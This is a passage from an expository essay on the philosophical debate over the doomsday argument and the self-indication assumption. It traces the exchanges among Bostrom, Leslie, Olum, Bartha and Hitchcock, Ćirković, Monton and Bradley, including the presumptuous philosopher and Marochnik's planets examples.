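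Olum treats the 1,010 people who might exist as he would 1,010 actual people. Only ten of them would exist if the coin landed heads, so before you look at your number, heads has a probability of 10/1,010, or about 1%. Seeing a low number again multiplies the odds of heads by 100, which brings its probability back to 1/2.

| Probability of heads | Room number unknown | Room number between 1 and 10 |
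|---|---|---|
| Leslie and Bostrom | 50% | 99% |
| Olum | 1% | 50% |

Heads stands for a short human history and the room number stands for birth rank, so the 99% probability of heads is the doomsday conclusion. The only disagreement is about what probability someone who knows only that they exist should assign to heads.

### Bostrom names the assumption

Bostrom named the disputed step the "self-indication axiom" in his "Investigations". He stated it as the claim that being an observer gives one "some reason to believe that the world contains many observers". Exact cancellation requires this reason to be proportional to the number of observers, but his first wording does not include that condition. "Investigations" is dated 1996, but it cites lectures from 1997 and an article due out in 1998, so he must have revised it later. He still called the claim an axiom in a mailing-list message of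 August 1998, and had changed the word to "assumption" by his doctoral thesis in 2000.

He then tried to use betting to decide whether the axiom is true, but the test doesn't favour either view. Suppose God creates ten people if a coin lands heads and one if it lands tails, and a bookmaker who exists either way offers each of them the same bet. Anyone who gives heads a probability of only 1/2 seems easy to exploit, since the bookmaker collects ten stakes on heads and risks one on tails. But the bookmaker is an observer too. Without the population weight, the chance of being the bookmaker is 1 in 11 on heads and 1 in 2 on tails, so the bookmaker should put the odds of heads at 2 to 11, while the people God created should put them at 20 to 11. The bookmaker settles ten times as many bets if the coin lands heads, which makes the effective odds for the bookmaker 20 to 11 as well, so neither side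 can expect to profit from the other. The two sides also agree if everyone applies the weight.

Counting correct guesses seems to favour giving more weight to a larger population. If everyone in this example guesses heads, either ten people are right or one is wrong. Olum later made the same point about his own coin toss, where a thousand possible people would be right to believe in tails and only ten to believe in heads. Bostrom had already answered that a person who wants to know how the coin landed has no reason to care how many others are right. He imagines a king who will spread true beliefs among his subjects if you expect his first child to be a son, and false ones if you expect a daughter. Expecting a son would then increase the number of people with true beliefs without making a son more likely.

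Bostrom had two objections to the weight itself. One, a favourite of Leslie's, is that if you give an infinite population any probability above zero, the weight raises that probability to one. Someone in the amnesia chamber would have to be certain that infinitely many people exist, even if they knew that the process producing people was extremely unlikely to produce infinitely many. Bostrom thought this objection very serious but not conclusive. A defender could accept the result, point out that infinities cause trouble elsewhere in probability and decision theory, or follow the philosopher David Lewis in holding that all possible worlds exist.

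Bostrom's other objection, which he owed partly to the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that your existence is no coincidence. A coincidence needs two independent things. If you come out of the amnesia chamber and learn that your birth rank is very low, you and that rank are independent, so it is reasonable to ask which hypothesis makes the match less surprising. You and your existence are not independent, because only someone who exists can take themselves as a sample. Bostrom says that to get evidence of a large population, someone would have to fill an urn with descriptions of all possible people, draw one, and then search the world for the person described. Finding that person would suggest that many people exist, but nobody found you that way. Bostrom was persuaded by this reasoning, though he thought it too loose to be a refutation.

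### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection is a story Bostrom told in his thesis and his 2002 book. In the year 2100, physicists have two candidate theories of everything and find them equally credible. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, the other a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because our existence already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times as likely to be true.

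In the doomsday argument, knowing one's birth rank cancels the extra weight that one's existence gives to larger populations. Bostrom argues that this can't happen in the physics case, because the physicists don't know their rank among all observers. He thinks the philosopher is obviously wrong, and that anyone who applies the weight to God's coin has to explain why they would not apply it to physics.

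The weight can also outweigh ordinary evidence about chances. Suppose God spins a wheel that has one chance in a thousand of producing a million people and otherwise produces one person. If you know only that the wheel produced you, the weight makes the odds about 1,000 to 1 that it produced a million people.

### Existence as old evidence

Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock found the cancellation independently and published it in *No One Knows the Date or the Hour* (1999). They accept the doomsday argument's claim that, given that we exist, the fact that we exist now favours an early end to humanity. But they argue that the fact that we exist at all favours a late end, and that in simple cases the two effects cancel.

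To justify the second effect, Bartha and Hitchcock turned to what philosophers of science call the problem of old evidence. A fact you have known all along already has a probability of 1, so under Bayes's rule it cannot support any theory. A physicist who devises a theory to explain a measurement made decades ago has this problem. One common solution is to work out what probabilities would be reasonable for someone who did not know the measurement, and then add it. Bartha and Hitchcock do the same with their own existence. For someone who did not yet take it for granted, existing would be more likely in a history with more people.

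In his annotated *Preprint archive*, Bostrom calls this the "disembodied souls approach". The label is unkind, but the two cases do differ, because plenty of people have not known a given measurement, while nobody has ever doubted that they exist.

Bartha and Hitchcock limited the exact cancellation to simple cases. They suggested that more complex ones call for non-standard probabilities, which can be infinitely small without being zero. The reason is easier to see in their companion paper on a game of Leslie's, *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets* (1999). They imagine an infinite population waiting in a random order. An executioner calls one person into a room and rolls two dice. A double six kills everyone in the room and ends the game. Otherwise they leave and nine more people come in, then ninety, and so on, with ten times as many each round.

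A long game uses many more people than a short one, so if the executioner calls you, you should think a long game more likely than you did before. This is another form of the population weight. The size of the effect depends on your chance of having each place in the queue, and in an infinite queue ordinary probabilities cannot make all the places equally likely. The probabilities must add up to 1, but they would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity if each were the same positive number. Infinitely small probabilities avoid this problem. But with them, hearing your name called lowers the probability that the game will ever end from 1 to 5/162, or about 3%. This resembles the result that troubled Bostrom, because a game that never ends uses infinitely many people.

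### Drawn at random or guaranteed a place

Olum inherited both the idea and the algebra. He added a sustained defence of the weight. Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, reject his conclusion, but they credit him with confronting objections that earlier users of the weight had left alone. (Milan Ćirković is an astronomer in Belgrade.)

The defence relies on two versions of an experiment. You are one of a very large pool of volunteers, each in a separate waiting room. An experimenter tosses a fair coin and fills ten numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. In the random version, she picks everyone from the pool at random. In the guaranteed version, she always includes you, picks the other 9 or 999 people from the pool, and puts you in a random room.

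If she draws at random, she is 100 times as likely to pick you when the coin lands tails. Being in a numbered room therefore makes tails 99% likely, and learning that your number is between 1 and 10 brings it back to 50%. If you had a guaranteed place, taking part is no evidence about the coin, so heads starts at 50% and a low number raises it to 99%. Olum expects everyone to accept both calculations, and he acknowledges that Bostrom, Bartha and Hitchcock had all used similar experiments. The remaining question is which version is more like being born.

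Olum chooses the random one, because God's coin toss treats everyone alike. Only ten rooms are sure to be filled, so at most ten people can have a guaranteed place. If the coin lands tails, at least 990 people must have started with different information. Olum says that to reason as Leslie does, you would have to believe that God was bound to create you however the coin landed, but might not have created most of your neighbours. The fact that you exist does not show that you were guaranteed to exist, just as being picked in a random draw does not show that a volunteer was guaranteed a place.

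This is a strong objection to anyone who thinks their existence is guaranteed, but Bostrom need not think so. On his view, the sample comes from the people who actually exist, and there was never a pool of possible people for God to draw from. Everyone in the thousand rooms can then start from 1/2 without anyone having a special place. Olum's volunteers all exist before the coin is tossed, which makes them too much like the waiting souls that Leslie rejected.

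### Oddities of treating possible people differently

Olum also had arguments that do not depend on the pool. Suppose God creates ten humans in rooms 1 to 10 and tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he also creates 990 chimpanzees in rooms 11 to 1,000. You know that you are one of the humans. Without the weight, the probability of heads is 99% if chimpanzees count among the observers you might have been, and 50% if they do not. You would therefore have to settle a question about chimpanzee minds even though you know you aren't a chimpanzee. With the weight, the probability is 50% either way. This is an advantage because Bostrom himself considered choosing which observers to count the main difficulty in assessing the doomsday argument.

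Olum also objects that Leslie and Bostrom's view makes the probability jump suddenly. Suppose a fair coin toss produces ten billion people on tails and a smaller, known number on heads. If you weight each hypothesis by the number of people it produces, the probability of heads falls smoothly towards zero as the smaller number shrinks. Leslie and Bostrom keep the probability at 1/2 even when heads would produce only one person, but it drops to zero when heads would produce nobody. Bostrom can defend the jump, because he holds that your existence is evidence against a hypothesis on which there would probably be no observers, but has no further bearing on how many there are.

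The supernova case is harder to accept. Suppose astronomers give a 90% chance that a nearby star will explode, which would do great damage without killing everyone. We firmly plan to colonise space if and only if it does, and colonisation would multiply the number of people who ever live by 1,000. An explosion would then make us extraordinarily early among all humans, so the doomsday correction cuts its probability from 90% to below 1%. The reasoning applies equally if the star has already exploded or failed to explode and any effects have yet to reach us. With the population weight, the probability stays at 90% whatever we plan.

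Ćirković (2001), in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, replies that influence on the past is absurd only if someone could use it to prevent its own cause, which cannot happen here. He also accuses Olum of confusing physical chances with degrees of belief. Given that distinction, nothing suggests that the plan affects the star. But people who reason this way still become much less worried about an explosion merely by deciding what they would do after it.

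If the coin is a quantum event, the answer may depend on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, both outcomes happen, so both groups of people exist and everyone accepts the weight. On an interpretation with a single outcome, Leslie and Bostrom reject it. Olum finds it strange that the risk of a disaster should depend on the interpretation. Bostrom and Ćirković welcome this, because it might give physicists a way to test the interpretations against each other. Suppose a theory gives a world with 10⁵⁰ observers a probability of only 10⁻³⁰, and otherwise predicts one with 10¹⁰. Finding ourselves in the crowded world would be almost incredible if only one world exists, but expected if both do, since nearly all observers would live there.

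### Marochnik's planets

Leslie argues against the weight with an example from astronomy. L. S. Marochnik had suggested that planets form only around stars near the corotation distance, where stars circle the centre of the galaxy at the same rate as its spiral arms. The Sun is close to that distance. Leslie thinks the Sun's position is strong evidence for the theory, and that the weight wrongly removes this support.

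Suppose a rival theory puts planets everywhere and so produces 1,000 times as many observers as Marochnik's theory, with the same number near corotation. If the two theories start out equally credible, weighting them by their number of observers favours the rival by 1,000 to 1. The Sun's position near corotation then favours Marochnik's theory by 1,000 to 1, so the two are equally credible again.

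Olum replies that the observation still makes Marochnik's theory 1,000 times more likely relative to its rival, but that the theory was much less likely than its rival to begin with. He compares the theories to two equally common kinds of galaxy, one with planets everywhere and one with planets only in a special zone. If you find that you live in such a zone, you should think the two kinds equally likely, because each contains half of all the planets in such zones. Olum admits that it is "quite counterintuitive" to reason in the same way about theories of which only one can be true.

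He also suggests that Marochnik's theory was unlikely in advance because astronomers might have refuted it at once by finding the Sun somewhere else. Ćirković objects that being easy to refute is usually considered a merit in a theory. His main complaint is that Olum begs the question, since the theory's low initial probability just restates the population weight. That complaint seems right, because Olum's reply shows that someone who accepts the weight can consistently take the Sun's position as strong evidence, but gives nobody else a reason to accept the weight.

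### Large universes and small priors

Olum accepts that the presumptuous philosopher is right if the two theories are equally credible before anyone counts observers, but he questions whether they would be. If you refuse a stranger's offer of $10 tomorrow for $1 today, and you care only about the expected return, you must think the chance of payment is below one in ten. You would still refuse if the stranger promised $10 million, so you must think the chance of that payment is below one in ten million. Your confidence has to fall at least as fast as the promise grows, or somebody could always name a sum large enough to get your dollar. Perhaps, Olum says, a theory should likewise lose probability in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. The extra weight a theory gets for having more observers would then cancel that penalty, and the physicists would still need their experiment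 to choose between the theories.

Monton points out that this changes the example, in which the physicists regard the theories as equally credible. Bostrom and Ćirković add that scientists who prefer simple theories want few independent assumptions rather than a small amount of matter, and that cosmologists are not reluctant to believe in an enormous universe. They devised a second example in which the two theories agree about the size of the universe, but one predicts a trillion times as many observers, so a penalty on size makes no difference.

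The penalty could instead apply to the number of observers. But a prior proportional to 1/N, multiplied by the weight N and the doomsday correction 1/N, gives 1/N, which restores the doomsday argument. This is the most damaging point in their reply, because Olum must either accept the philosopher's conclusion or give up the cancellation.

In the second story, the philosopher bets on the crowded universe and loses $10,000. The experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of giving the wrong result, so the philosopher, who began with odds of a trillion to one in favor of the crowded universe, still has odds of a million to one and gladly bets again. The comic story proves little, because Bostrom and Ćirković chose the experiment's result. If the weight given to the crowded universe is correct, such a loss would almost never happen.

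Bostrom and Ćirković also reject the doomsday argument, because they think the observers you should compare yourself with may depend on what you know at the moment. The exchange did not settle the problem of infinite populations, which, as Ćirković noted, Olum had avoided.

Monton agrees with Bostrom that the philosopher is unreasonable, but tries to defend giving extra weight to larger populations by showing that the doomsday correction applies even to people who don't know their birth rank. Any description that fits exactly one person will do. Monton used being alone at a certain address in Lexington, Kentucky, for one minute on 9 April 2002. If N people will ever live, the chance of being the person who fits is 1/N, so the correction is the same as for a birth rank. The philosopher can use such a description too, and the correction then cancels the trillion-to-one odds.

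Bostrom replies in his *Preprint archive* that everyone comes from some region, so this reasoning would give everyone grounds to favour the smaller universe, whatever they observed. Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, also argues that Monton's attempt fails. The calculation works only if both theories make it equally likely that somebody fits the description. Monton meets this condition by choosing a region of space and time in which the theories predict the same number of people. If the description instead lists only what a person can observe, without specifying where in the universe they are, a universe with a trillion times as many people is generally more likely to contain someone who fits it, so the philosopher again has reason to favour the larger universe.
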